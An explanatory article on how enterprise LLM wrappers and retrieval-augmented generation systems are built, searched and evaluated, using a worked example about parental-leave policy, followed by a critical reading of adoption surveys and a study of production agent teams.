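# Retrieval-augmented generation and LLM wrappers in enterprises: how they are built, how they fail, and why their reliability is hard to measure

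## How LLM wrappers and retrieval-augmented generation work

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that extends the text it receives by predicting one token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) at a time. Most companies that use LLMs rent access to a model from a firm such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or run one that anyone can download, rather than training their own. The software they put around the model, called an LLM wrapper, sends it prompts and processes its replies. Often the wrapper first searches the company's documents and gives the model the passages it finds along with the question, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). According to *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026), industry reports list question answering over a company's own data among the most valuable uses of generative AI.

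A retrieval-augmented system can give a wrong answer even when the model works as usual, for example if a PDF was badly converted, the search missed the right page or nobody deleted an old policy. In an invented example, Niamh, an engineer at a company with offices in Dublin and Berlin, asks the staff assistant, "How many weeks of parental leave does the Dublin office give?" Since January 2026 the answer has been 20 weeks, or 10 for people in their first year, but the company's files still include a 2022 handbook with the old figure of 16.

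### The parts of a wrapper

An LLM retains nothing from one request to the next, so anything that should affect the answer has to be in the prompt. Most of a wrapper's work is assembling that prompt. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) divides a prompt into an instruction that sets the general behaviour, context such as the conversation so far, and the task, such as the user's question. Developers usually call the instruction the system prompt. For Niamh's assistant, it might tell the model to answer only questions about company policy, keep replies short and send legal questions to HR.

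Developers write the rest as a template with blanks that the software fills in for each request. Small changes in wording can change a model's replies a good deal, as Weber notes, so careful teams number their templates and keep the old ones. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026), which compares tools for building a company chatbot, among other things, assigns one layer of the software to choose the prompt version, fill it in, send descriptions of the available tools to the model, check the output, and keep provider-specific code separate from everything else. That separation lets a company change models without rebuilding its chatbot, so the assistant Niamh used in March and the one she uses in June may run on different models under the same name.

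The wrapper also stores the conversation and sends it again with each new message. Long conversations cost more and eventually exceed the model's context window, so the wrapper trims them. *A Declarative Language for Building And Orchestrating LLM-Powered Agent Workflows* (2025) describes a common scheme that keeps the latest messages in a sliding window and replaces older ones with a summary. If Niamh mentioned early on that she joined four months ago and the summary omits it, the model can't take it into account when she asks about leave, and will probably give her the figure for longer-serving staff.

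An LLM produces only text, but tool calls let it look things up and make changes through the wrapper. The prompt describes some functions, such as one that fetches an employee's remaining leave days. The model answers with a function's name and the values to put in, and the wrapper runs the function and sends the result back to the model in a further request. Because the wrapper holds the passwords and runs the functions, it can also refuse a call. Services increasingly describe their functions in a shared format, the Model Context Protocol, which saves developers from writing a new connection for each service.

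The wrapper can check the model's reply, and many of these checks concern format. If another program expects a number in a field named "weeks" and the model returns a paragraph, the wrapper sends the request again. A format check doesn't catch a wrong number, so it accepts 16 weeks as readily as 20. Some companies also add a guardrail, which is another model or a set of rules that blocks inputs and outputs that violate safety, access or compliance requirements.

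*Solve it with EASE* (2025) describes a framework in which an LLM proposes solutions to a task and gets feedback on them. For each call, the framework's connector logs the model's identity, the timing and the number of tokens. These logs are enough to work out the bill, but finding out months later why a user got a wrong answer would also require the prompt version, the search terms, the passages sent to the model and the state of the document collection on the day of the answer.

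### Where the name RAG comes from

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, joined two networks that earlier work had already trained: a search component and BART, a text generator with 400 million parameters, tiny by present standards. They cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million pieces of 100 words and turned each piece into a list of numbers, so that the search component could find the pieces closest to a question. Their generator did not take in all the pieces at once. In the simpler of two versions it worked out how probable an answer was given each piece separately, and the system added up the results, weighting each by how strongly the search favoured that piece:

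p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(piece | question) × p(answer | question, piece)

The sum includes only the few top-ranked passages. Training adjusted the generator and the question encoder together but left the encoded Wikipedia passages unchanged. The system set records on three question-answering benchmarks, and the researchers could update its knowledge by replacing the Wikipedia index with another.

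Enterprise systems simplify this idea by putting search results into the prompt as text instead of training the retriever and language model jointly. This works with any model that accepts a long enough prompt. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, a review by Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), defines RAG today as a frozen language model coupled with outside documents that a company can update. The review explains that the model is frozen because teaching it a client's files by adjusting its weights requires access to those weights, which is unavailable for most commercial models.

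The name has also spread to quite different systems, so two products sold as "RAG" may have little in common except that both search before they answer. Naive RAG passes the model a fixed number of documents from one search, and "enhanced" RAG adds steps around that search. In both, the developer fixes the sequence and the LLM only writes an answer from the material it receives. In agentic RAG, the model decides what to search for, how often, and when to stop. Tang and colleagues stress that a system is agentic only if the model's own output steers the search, since a developer can also write repeated searches into a fixed program.

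### Building the index

Most of the work in an ordinary RAG system happens before anyone asks a question. The software first parses the files, extracting plain text from PDFs, slides, web pages and Word documents. Errors at this stage are easy to miss. If the columns in a table of leave allowances run together, Berlin's figure can end up beside Dublin's name, and every later step will use the wrong figure.

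Next the software cuts the text into chunks, which it stores and retrieves as units. The simplest method uses windows of fixed length that overlap, so that a sentence cut off at the end of one chunk appears whole in the next. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, the guide to its hosted search, gives a default of 800 tokens with an overlap of 400. At those settings, a handbook of 4,000 tokens becomes nine chunks, and the index holds nearly every sentence twice. In *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion* (Medrano, Verma and Chhabra, 2026), a team at Dell used chunks of 512 tokens to test a pipeline close to its production system. Fixed windows take little computation and are predictable, but they split arguments between chunks. Some methods have a language model choose the boundaries, which requires running it over the whole collection.

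An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but those in the table below have three, few enough to do the arithmetic by hand. Niamh's company has five documents on the subject, and each chunk is one sentence to keep the example small.

| Chunk | Text | Who may read it | Embedding |
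|---|---|---|---|
| Dublin handbook (2022) | The Dublin office gives 16 weeks of parental leave. | All staff | (9, 6, 2) |
| Ireland policy (2026), main rule | Staff employed in Ireland may take 20 paid weeks off after the birth or adoption of a child. | All staff | (6, 3, 2) |
| Ireland policy (2026), new staff | Staff with less than one year of service may take 10 paid weeks. | All staff | (2, 1, 2) |
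| HR memo (2026) | Proposal: raise parental leave at the Dublin office to 24 weeks in 2027. | HR only | (7, 4, 4) |
| Berlin handbook (2025) | The Berlin office gives 18 weeks of parental leave. | All staff | (6, 2, 3) |
| Dublin building guide (2024) | The Dublin office has 40 parking spaces. | All staff | (0, 3, 4) |

Two things in this collection will cause trouble. The splitter has separated the Irish policy's main rule from its exception for new staff. The current policy also uses none of the obvious words, such as "Dublin" or "parental leave", while the outdated handbook answers the question almost in Niamh's words. One remedy for the mismatch in wording is to have a model write likely questions for each chunk ("How much parental leave do I get in Dublin?") and store them with it. According to Tang and colleagues, this works best when the documents are stable and the form of the questions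 is predictable.

The index stores each chunk with its title, date and a copy of its access rights. Microsoft's Azure AI Search, a common base for company systems, compares the identity of the person asking with the permissions stored in the index, so a change in the original system takes effect only after the next synchronisation. If HR withdraws a file from general view in the morning and the synchronisation runs at midnight, the file stays searchable all day. The software also has to copy the document's sensitivity label to every chunk, or the filter will not cover the chunks. *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026), written by Microsoft engineers, recommends filtering on fixed account identifiers.

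Deletions also take time to take effect, so in OpenAI's service a removed file may keep appearing in results for a short while. But the 2022 handbook is still in the index because nobody removed it. It parsed cleanly and its embedding is fine, and nothing in the procedure so far detects that a newer document has replaced it.

### From question to answer

Many systems rewrite a user's question before searching, because people word questions differently from the way documents are written. In OpenAI's example, "I'd like to know the height of the main office building" becomes "primary office building height". Niamh's question becomes "parental leave weeks Dublin office". Other systems split a complicated question into several searches, or have a model write an imaginary answer and search for text that resembles it. A bad rewrite is hard to notice afterwards. If the rewrite had dropped "Dublin",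 the search would still have returned results, and the assistant would have answered from them.

The search itself usually runs in two ways side by side. Keyword search mostly means BM25, a scoring formula that adds up a value for each query word found in the chunk. Rare words count for more, and matches in long chunks count for less. For words that occur once in a chunk, with the customary settings, it comes to:

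score(chunk) = Σ weight(word) × 2.2 / (1 + 1.2 × (0.25 + 0.75 × length / average length))

weight(word) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

Here N is the number of chunks in the index and n is the number that contain the word. "Dublin" occurs in three of the six chunks and has a weight of 0.69, while "weeks" occurs in five and has a weight of 0.24. The old handbook contains all five query words and scores 3.03. The main rule of the current policy shares only "weeks" with the query and ranks last, with a score of 0.20.

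Embedding search compares text by meaning. The embedding model turns the query into a list of numbers, or vector, too, here (2, 2, 1). The software then computes the cosine similarity between the query and each chunk by multiplying their vectors position by position, adding up the results, and dividing the sum by the product of the vectors' magnitudes.

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The main rule of the Irish policy scores (2×6 + 2×3 + 1×2) / (3 × 7) = 20/21, or 0.95, which puts it in third place. An example from OpenAI shows the same effect. For the question "When did we go to the moon?", a sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 gets a similarity of 65% despite sharing no words with the query, while a sentence about eating a moon cake gets 28% despite sharing many. Keyword search is stronger mainly on names, product codes and other rare strings, because embeddings tend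 to blur the difference between one part number and another.

The wrapper now has two ranked lists to merge, and it cannot just add the scores. OpenSearch's *Reciprocal rank fusion*, documentation for a widely used search engine, makes the point with a BM25 score of 12.4 and a vector similarity of 0.87, numbers on scales that have nothing to do with each other. In Niamh's case adding them would put the parking guide (1.35 + 0.67) well ahead of the current leave policy (0.20 + 0.95). Reciprocal rank fusion ignores the scores and uses only the positions:

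score(d) = Σ 1 / (k + rank of d in each list)

Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009) proposed reciprocal rank fusion in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, and set its constant k to 60 after a pilot that merged 30 rankings. The exact value made little difference, as their measure of search quality was 0.2145 at k = 60, 0.2072 at k = 0 and 0.2098 at k = 500. Search products still use 60, although they commonly merge two lists rather than 30. A large k reduces the differences between ranks. At k = 60, first place in a list is worth 1/61 and sixth place 1/66, about 8% less.

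| Chunk | BM25 score (rank) | Cosine (rank) | Merged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dublin handbook (2022) | 3.03 (1) | 0.970 (1) | 0.03279 |
| HR memo | 2.62 (2) | 0.963 (2) | 0.03226 |
| Berlin handbook | 2.27 (3) | 0.905 (4) | 0.03150 |
| Ireland policy, main rule | 0.20 (6) | 0.952 (3) | 0.03102 |
| Dublin building guide | 1.35 (4) | 0.667 (6) | 0.03078 |
| Ireland policy, new staff | 0.23 (5) | 0.889 (5) | 0.03077 |

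Niamh does not work in HR and is not allowed to see the memo ranked second. If the system keeps the top three chunks and then removes those she may not read, only the old handbook and the Berlin handbook remain, and the main rule of the current Irish policy, ranked fourth, is left out. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) describes how a system that filters after searching wastes computation on text the user cannot read, and misses relevant passages unless it fetches many more than it needs. If the search skips the memo from the start, the main rule moves up to third place and is included.

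Late filtering is also the weakest protection, because a single failed check puts the memo in the prompt. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls it insufficient alone and recommends filtering by stored access rights during the search, with the late filter as a backstop. For the most sensitive documents, it favours a separate index that ordinary searches exclude. With separate indexes, however, a company has to store shared documents several times, and an HR manager's question must run against both indexes.

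A reranker then reorders the three remaining chunks. It is a second, slower model that takes the question and one chunk as a single input and scores how well they fit. This tends to be more precise than comparing two lists of numbers made separately, but it is far too slow for a whole collection, so the reranker scores only the chunks left after the first search. Suppose it gives the old handbook 0.97, the Irish policy 0.90 and the Berlin handbook 0.12, and the system keeps the top two. The old handbook's high score is correct even though its rule has been superseded. The reranker measures relevance, and the rule still covers Dublin parental leave, which is the subject of the question.

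The order of these steps varies between products. Microsoft's search merges the keyword and embedding lists before reranking, as its *Relevance scoring in hybrid search using Reciprocal Rank Fusion (RRF)* explains. The Dell team searched with both the user's wording and a paraphrase, reranked each set of results, then merged them, although in its tests the extra search did little for the passages that reached the model. Real systems also keep more than two chunks. Dell's used ten, and OpenAI's hosted search returns up to ten by default, which a company can raise to fifty.

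The wrapper then assembles the prompt from the system prompt, an instruction to answer only from the passages below and cite them by number, the two passages, and the question. The answer now depends largely on the template. If it includes each passage's title and date, and the instruction is to prefer the latest, the model will most likely answer "20 weeks" and cite the Irish policy. If the template includes only the text of the passages, the prompt contains two different figures with no indication of which is current, and the sentence with 16 matches the question more closely.

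Citations are added last. The model writes a marker after a claim, and the wrapper turns the marker into a link to the file. Hosted services do this automatically. OpenAI, for example, returns the file's name and the place in the answer where each citation belongs. Niamh still has to open the linked document to check whether it supports the claim and to notice its date.

### What counts as a good answer

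Correctness means that an answer is true and responds to the question. Groundedness, which some papers call "faithfulness", means that the sources given to the model support the answer's claims. People often treat these as one property, which causes a lot of confusion about RAG. The leave example shows the difference.

Suppose the assistant replies "16 weeks" and cites a sentence in the 2022 handbook that gives exactly that figure. The answer is fully grounded in its source, but it is wrong. A person or program that checks the answer against the cited sentence will pass it, because this check assumes the source is correct.

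Suppose the filter ran late and only the old handbook and the Berlin handbook reached the model, but the assistant still replied "20 weeks" and cited the handbook. The answer is correct, yet neither passage contains the number 20. Perhaps the company's public careers page was in the model's training data, or the figure was a lucky guess. Lewis and colleagues found in 2020 that, on one benchmark, their system correctly answered 11.8% of questions for which none of the retrieved documents contained the answer. Such answers help in a quiz, but they are a problem at work because Niamh cannot verify them, and the model may give the same figure next year, when the rule changes.

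Testing only whether final answers are correct also does not show where an error began, as Tang and colleagues point out. When the assistant replies "16 weeks", the search may have missed the current policy, or it may have found the policy and the model used the other passage. The first problem calls for repairs to the search, and the second calls for a better prompt or model.

Completeness concerns what an answer leaves out. The answer "20 weeks", with a link to the Irish policy, is true of the Dublin office in general and its source supports it, but Niamh, four months into the job, would get 10. The index contained the sentence that covers her, but that sentence came last in the merged ranking because it mentions neither Dublin nor parents. It was therefore left out of the prompt, and the model could not use it.

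Abstention means declining to answer because the evidence is missing. If the Irish policy and the old handbook were both absent, the remaining chunks would cover Berlin's leave and Dublin's parking. The system should then say that the available documents do not give the Dublin figure and name someone to ask. Answering with Berlin's 18 weeks would be an error. Declining when the answer is in the chunks would also be an error, so abstention is hard to judge without knowing what the search returned. Researchers use the term "sufficient context" for retrieved passages that together contain enough to answer the question.

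Finally, run-to-run consistency means that the system gives equivalent answers when asked the same question again. "Twenty weeks" and "You can take 20 weeks" are equivalent, but "20" and "16" are not. Answers vary partly because models commonly pick each token at random, weighted by probability. If the prompt contains both the handbook and the policy without dates, Niamh might get 20 and her colleague 16. A system can also be consistently wrong, as it will be if it only ever retrieves the old handbook. None of these properties is enough on its own for reliability, which means behaving correctly over repeated questions, over time and in actual use.

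### Which design a company picks, and why

Many tasks need no retrieval because the user or another program supplies the text. A plain wrapper is suited to drafting, translating, summarising a message or routing an e-mail to the right department, and it has no index to maintain or copied permissions to keep up to date. Some wrappers run inside automated workflows that nobody watches step by step. If Niamh asks a plain wrapper about leave in Dublin, it can draw only on the model's training, so the most useful instruction to put in its system prompt is to refer her elsewhere.

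A company with only a handful of documents can skip the search and put all of them in the prompt, which removes the risk that a search will miss the exception for new staff. But 200 pages at about 500 tokens each add 100,000 tokens to every question, compared with 1,600 for two ordinary chunks. Models also tend to make poorer use of material in the middle of a long prompt. Whoever compiles the set must still leave out the 2022 handbook and make sure that everyone who can ask questions is allowed to read everything in the set.

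Single-pass RAG, the procedure just applied to Niamh's question, is the usual choice for large, mixed collections of manuals, reports and policies. Each question costs about the same, and testers can examine each stage separately. Its weakness is that it searches only once. Red Hat, a software company that sells AI platforms, argues that a wrong passage cannot be corrected at a later stage once it has entered the prompt, which is true of single-pass RAG.

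Agentic RAG lets the model search again after seeing the first results. Having received both 16 and 20, it runs a second search for the date the Irish policy took effect, and perhaps a third for exceptions. This suits questions whose searches can't be planned in advance, such as a comparison of leave rules across twelve countries. It also suits content that changes too often to index well, because the model can query a live intranet search. However, cost and waiting time vary with each question, and the model can stop too early. If the first search had returned only the old handbook, the model would have had no sign that it needed another. Tang and colleagues judge that a fixed workflow may be cheaper and more reliable for simple questions.

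If the HR system has a table of leave entitlements with columns for office, weeks, start date and end date, the model can write a database query, and the wrapper runs it and returns the row. This is the natural design for figures, totals and anything that changes daily, since the source is the live record and holds one current value for Dublin. But a query that omits the end-date condition returns both 16 and 20 weeks, one of them out of date, or whichever row comes first. Knowledge graphs store entities and the relations between them, which helps with questions that depend on those relations, such as which offices under a given director offer more than 18 weeks. A person or a model must extract the relations first. If a company wants strict types and rules, its staff must write the scheme by hand and revise it as the business changes, ongoing work that is risky to underestimate.

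A company can also leave the retrieval to the model provider. It uploads files to OpenAI's file search or Google's similar File Search tool, and the provider splits, embeds, indexes and searches them. A small team can have this running in an afternoon. Storage at OpenAI is free for the first gigabyte, then costs 10 cents per gigabyte per day. According to an earlier version of OpenAI's documentation, the service rewrites queries, breaks up complicated ones, runs keyword and embedding searches, and reranks the results. In the current version the model decides whether to search, which makes the design a little agentic, so Niamh may get an answer that involved no search.

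The company gives up some control. It can set the chunk size, the number of results and the balance between keywords and embeddings. It can also attach up to 16 labels to a file and filter by them. These labels are the obvious place to record who may read each file, but the company's own software has to keep them accurate. If the company leaves the ranking method on "auto", the provider chooses the method and may change it later.

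Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into office software. When a user types a request in Word or Teams, it searches for related e-mails, chats and files through Microsoft Graph, the interface to the company's Microsoft data. It adds what it finds to the prompt, sends that to an LLM and returns the reply to the application. A single switch, which Microsoft calls Work IQ, controls whether it may use work data. Weber surveyed nine systems sold or published as copilots and found that typically a router matches the request to one of a set of narrow functions that operate the host program. In most of the commercial ones, the user confirms the result or can undo it.

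Copilot is attractive because the documents, accounts and access rights are already in place, so the company has nothing to build. According to Microsoft, Copilot retrieves only what the person asking can already open. This protects the HR memo if its permissions were set properly, but if the memo has been sitting unnoticed in a folder open to all staff, a question about parental leave can now bring it up. The company also cannot adjust the chunking or the reranker, so if Copilot keeps answering "16 weeks", the practical fix is to delete the 2022 handbook from SharePoint.

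## Surveys of adoption and of how teams build and test

Government statistics on how many companies use AI of any kind give a rough upper limit on how many could be running a wrapper or a RAG system. They are a useful check on industry surveys, which report much higher numbers.

### Official statistics

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau surveys a nationally representative sample of businesses. According to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the share that had used AI in the previous two weeks stayed between 17% and 20% from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026, ending at 19.8%. The rate was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees, 32% among those with 100 to 249, and under 20% among those with four or fewer. By sector, it ranged from about 14% in retail to 39.7% in information. TechInformed describes a Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper with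 a newer figure of just over 21% for the second quarter of 2026.

These numbers are not comparable with older ones because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025. It used to ask about AI "in producing goods or services", which left out simple tasks such as drafting e-mails, and it now asks about AI in any business function. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that, under the old wording, about 9% of firms expected in early 2025 to be using AI within six months, and actual use by the end of June was in line with that. Some of the apparent doubling between mid-2025 and the winter therefore comes from the new question.

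Estimates of adoption also depend on whether a survey counts firms or workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, puts adoption at 18% of firms for the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Surveying workers gives a higher figure. In the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), 41% of workers used generative AI for their job in November 2025, up from 33% in August 2024. Part of the gap between the firm and worker figures is probably due to staff using chatbots that their employers don't know about or don't think worth reporting.

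Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, has a similar figure for a different population, EU businesses with at least ten employees. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports that 20% of them used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021. The share was 42% in Denmark and 5.2% in Romania. In Eurostat's breakdown by type of use, 11.8% of businesses used AI to analyse written language and 8.8% used it to generate written or spoken language. The second group is the closest match to the systems described here, though it includes any firm where someone drafts letters in ChatGPT.

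### Where "51% of enterprises use RAG" comes from

Figures for RAG itself come from industry surveys, mostly by investors, vendors and trade publications. The widely repeated statistic that 51% of enterprises use RAG, up from 31% a year earlier, comes from Menlo Ventures' *2024: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2024). Menlo surveyed 600 US IT decision-makers at companies with 50 or more employees between 24 September and 8 October 2024. It is a venture capital firm that has invested in Pinecone, which sells a database for storing embeddings, and in Unstructured, which sells software for parsing documents.

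The 31% is from the previous year's edition (Tully, Ionita and Xiao, 2023), a survey of 453 executives in the US and Europe. It is a share of "AI adopters", not of all companies surveyed. In the same report, 55% of enterprises used some form of AI. If those are the adopters, the 31% is about 17% of the companies surveyed.

Menlo doesn't state what the 51% is a share of. Nearby figures in the report use different bases, with 9% of production models fine-tuned (adjusted by further training) and 12% of implementations powered by agents. The 2023 edition put fine-tuning at 19% of AI adopters, so the two editions can't show whether its use halved in a year. The rise from 31% to 51% may have the same problem, and it also compares executives on two continents with IT managers in one country.

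The popular claim that half of all enterprises were using RAG in 2024 is very hard to believe unless the official Census survey misses a great deal. In spring 2026, a year and a half after Menlo's survey, only 37% of US firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI for anything. The narrower claim that RAG was common in late 2024 among companies already building with LLMs does hold up. Menlo's next edition, by Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), surveyed 495 decision-makers at companies already using AI and ranks RAG second to prompt design as a way of adapting a model. It classes only 16% of enterprise deployments as true agents, in which the model plans, acts and adjusts to the results.

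Another figure in circulation, 86%, is a worse measure of RAG adoption. K2view's *GenAI adoption 2024* (2024) presents it as the share of organisations that augment their LLMs "using frameworks like Retrieval Augmented Generation". K2view sells software that supplies company data to chatbots, and it surveyed 300 enterprises already working on generative AI. Zarecki explains for the company in *Generative AI adoption is still in its infancy* that the 86% covers RAG, fine-tuning and prompt engineering in any combination, so it could include a firm that had only written a careful system prompt.

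Zarecki also reports that 12% had moved RAG into full production, while only 2% had any generative AI use case in full production. If both percentages refer to all 300 respondents, 36 had RAG in full production but only 6 had any generative AI in full production. Both figures can be correct only if the RAG question went to a much smaller group of about 50. Lucidworks, which sells search software, reports in *What Is Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) and How Can It Enhance Digital Experiences?* that about 80% of enterprises use RAG, a figure it credits to the research firm Gartner.

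### How much a change in a small survey can mean

The technology news site VentureBeat surveyed organisations with 100 or more employees in January, February and March 2026. *The retrieval rebuild* (2026), its article on the results, reports that intent to adopt hybrid retrieval "tripled", from 10.3% to 33.3%. Hybrid retrieval combines keyword and embedding search, as Niamh's assistant does. Between 45 and 58 people answered each month, and VentureBeat calls the data directional.

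The percentages fit 6 people out of 58 in January and 15 out of 45 in March, so the headline depends on nine more people choosing one option. For two separate random samples, the usual 95% range for the difference between two shares is:

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

With p₁ = 6/58 and p₂ = 15/45, the difference is 23.0 points and its standard error is 8.1 points, which gives a 95% interval of 23 ± 16. The true rise could be anywhere from about 7 to about 39 points, or growth by a factor of anywhere from 1.4 to more than seven. Some rise is likely if the samples are random draws from the same population.

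The monthly samples probably aren't comparable. January's respondents came heavily from technology and software companies, and later months had a wider mix. VentureBeat uses this difference to explain why the share expecting long prompts to replace retrieval fell from 15.5% to 6.7%, but doesn't apply it to the hybrid retrieval result, although the same people answered both questions. The share with no RAG in production also rose, from 8.6% (5 people) in January to 22.2% (10 people) in March. Companies rarely dismantle a working system within two months, so the rise more likely came from different kinds of company answering in March.

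The survey also found that the share of respondents naming evaluation and relevance testing as their main area of new spending fell from 32.8% to 15.6%. The same formula puts that fall between 1 and 33 points. The share judging their systems by whether responses are correct fell from 67.2% to 53.3%, but the range for this change runs from a fall of 33 points to a rise of 5, so there may have been no change. VentureBeat interprets the drop as a sign that buyers' idea of good retrieval is maturing.

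In a later VentureBeat survey of 101 respondents, 40% used OpenAI's file search and 38% used Google's Vertex AI Search, more than used any specialist database. Each figure is uncertain by about 9 points either way, so the 2-point gap doesn't show which of the two is more widely used. Still, hosted retrieval has clearly become a common choice among respondents, 57% of whom planned to switch or add a provider within the year.

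### What respondents mean by "production"

Surveys differ most on how many companies have moved past trials. *RAG Emerges as the Connective Tissue of Enterprise AI*, an article in the database trade magazine DBTA, reports on a survey of executives and managers that Unisphere Research ran with a software vendor. The organisers of the AI Infra Summit polled attendees at their own meeting of chief executives. The table compares these two surveys with K2view's and VentureBeat's.

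| Survey | Who answered | What the share counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2view | 300 enterprises working on generative AI, 2024 | At least one use case in full production | 2% |
| DBTA | 382 executives and managers, mainly at North American firms with over $500 million in revenue | LLMs in production in some capacity | At least 27% |
| *The retrieval rebuild* | 45 people at organisations with 100 or more staff, March 2026 | Everyone except those with no production RAG | 78% |
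| AI Infra Summit | Senior leaders at a summit, April 2026 | Past the pilot phase | 95% |

Some of the spread reflects two years of real growth. Much of it must come from differences in who was surveyed and in what they meant by "in production", because respondents decide for themselves whether a tool used by thirty people in one department qualifies. "RAG" is just as loose a term, since an assistant that searches one folder of HR policies and one that searches a whole company's files both count as a yes. Elastic's *What's stopping your search-powered AI apps from delivering?* reports that 65% of more than 330 IT leaders said their AI applications use less than a quarter of their organisation's data, though Elastic sells search software and has an interest in that gap.

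### How teams build and test

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence of what teams do once they have a system. The study, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covers more than RAG because its subject is agents, meaning LLM programs that carry out a task in several steps using tools. The researchers, from Berkeley, Stanford, Illinois, IBM and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, collected their data between April and November 2025.

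They interviewed 20 teams for 30 to 90 minutes each, starting with contacts in their professional networks and adding others they met at technical events. Fourteen of the teams' systems were in full production and six were in final pilots. They also ran a 47-question online survey, publicised through a Berkeley summit and online course, a San Francisco meetup and social media. It drew 306 valid responses, but only 111 respondents stated what stage their system had reached. The main results use the 86 whose systems were in production or a pilot. Every question was optional, so many results are based on far fewer than 86 answers.

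| Finding | Share | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Model used off the shelf, without further training | 70% | 20 interviews |
| Fixed workflow | 80% | 20 interviews |
| Agentic RAG pipeline | 45% | 20 interviews |
| No benchmark set | 75% | 20 interviews |
| Fewer than 10 steps before a person steps in | 68% | 60 survey answers |
| People check the output | 74% | 31 survey answers |
| An LLM judge checks the output | 52% | 31 survey answers |
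| Written rules check the output | 42% | 31 survey answers |

Teams tightly limit what these systems can do on their own. Sixteen of the 20 set the sequence of tasks in advance. One insurance system always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity and then identifies risks, and the model has freedom only within each step. The nine agentic RAG cases include single agents that search through tool calls and pipelines of more than twenty subtasks in which developers configured the retrieval for each subtask. Tang and colleagues' definition requires the model's own output to steer the search, so some of the nine might not qualify.

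Seventeen of the 20 teams use closed models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and most adapt them only through prompts. Further training takes effort, and they would have to repeat it whenever the provider replaced the model. Upgrades cause trouble even without further training, because prompts and tests come to depend on one model's behavior. One team kept an old model running beside the new one because the newer model broke its workflow.

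Fifteen of the 20 teams have no benchmark set, which Pan and colleagues define as a curated list of tasks with expected outputs. They rely on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions and the team compares the results. Of the other five, one built its set from scratch with expert labels and four assembled theirs from existing logs, test cases, and support tickets. In the survey, 39% of respondents combined human checks with an LLM judge. None of the interviewed teams used a judge alone. Two said they have the judge score its confidence in each response, then send experts the low-scoring responses and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. How well this works depends on how accurate the judge's confidence scores are.

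The teams gave practical reasons for doing so little formal testing. In regulated fields no public test data exists, and two teams spent months collecting and labelling their own. A company that sells communication agents adapts the tools and the dialogue to every client, so a test set written for one client doesn't fit the next. Feedback can also arrive very late. The insurance team learns of its agent's mistakes when money is lost or a patient's approval is delayed. Programming is the exception, because the team can compile the code and run its tests within minutes. No such quick check or simple rule can judge answers about HR policy or compliance. It is also hard to compare an agent with the process it replaced when that process was a mixture of people, documents and ageing software. Only 39% of survey respondents made any such comparison.

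The percentages are weaker evidence than the reasons. With 31 answers, 74% means 23 people, and even a random sample of that size would leave the true share anywhere between about 57% and 86%. For the LLM judges the range is 35% to 68%. This sample wasn't random, and who was asked made a large difference within the study. Of the survey respondents with deployed agents, 61% used a ready-made framework such as LangChain, compared with 15% of the 20 teams interviewed. The same researchers asked both groups about the same subject in the same year, and the answers were 46 points apart because the people were different. Pan and colleagues acknowledge the bias towards their own networks and ask readers not to treat their figures as fixed estimates of prevalence.

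The survey gives only limited support to the main conclusion, that reliability is the biggest obstacle. Eleven of 29 respondents (38%) ranked "core technical performance" as their hardest problem, but that category also includes speed, scalability and computing costs. The interviews support the conclusion better, since many teams described limiting what their agents could do to contain errors. Six teams let their agents read data but not change anything.

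Neither the interviews nor the survey measured how often these systems are wrong. Pan and colleagues define reliability as the probability of operating without failure for a given period in a given environment, but they collected builders' accounts of their own products and describe direct audits as follow-up work. Interviewed teams said that agents taking minutes were still ten times faster than people, and 83% of the respondents who had considered an alternative preferred the agent. These are judgements about speed and preference from people whose systems had already reached deployment.

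Even a report that people check the output gives less assurance than it seems to, because Pan and colleagues include checking by end users. Niamh's employer, for example, could truthfully have told the survey that it had a RAG system in production with a human in the loop, even if that human was Niamh and the assistant was still telling her 16 weeks.

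## Experiments on finding the right passage

Testing the search alone is easier than testing a whole assistant, because nobody has to judge the wording of an answer. A tester needs a list of questions and, for each one, a record of which documents contain the answer. Researchers call these records relevance labels and the documents gold documents. A script then runs the search on each question and counts how often it returns the gold documents.

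### How researchers score a search

The hit rate at k is the share of questions for which at least one gold document appears among the top k results. Recall at k measures how much of the gold material the search found:

recall = gold documents among the top k / all gold documents

For Niamh's question about parental leave, the gold documents are the two chunks of the 2026 Irish policy that contain the main rule and the exception for new staff. Her assistant's search sent the model the main rule and the outdated handbook, so its recall is 1/2. The question still counts as a hit, with full credit in the hit rate, although the model never received the exception, which applies to her.

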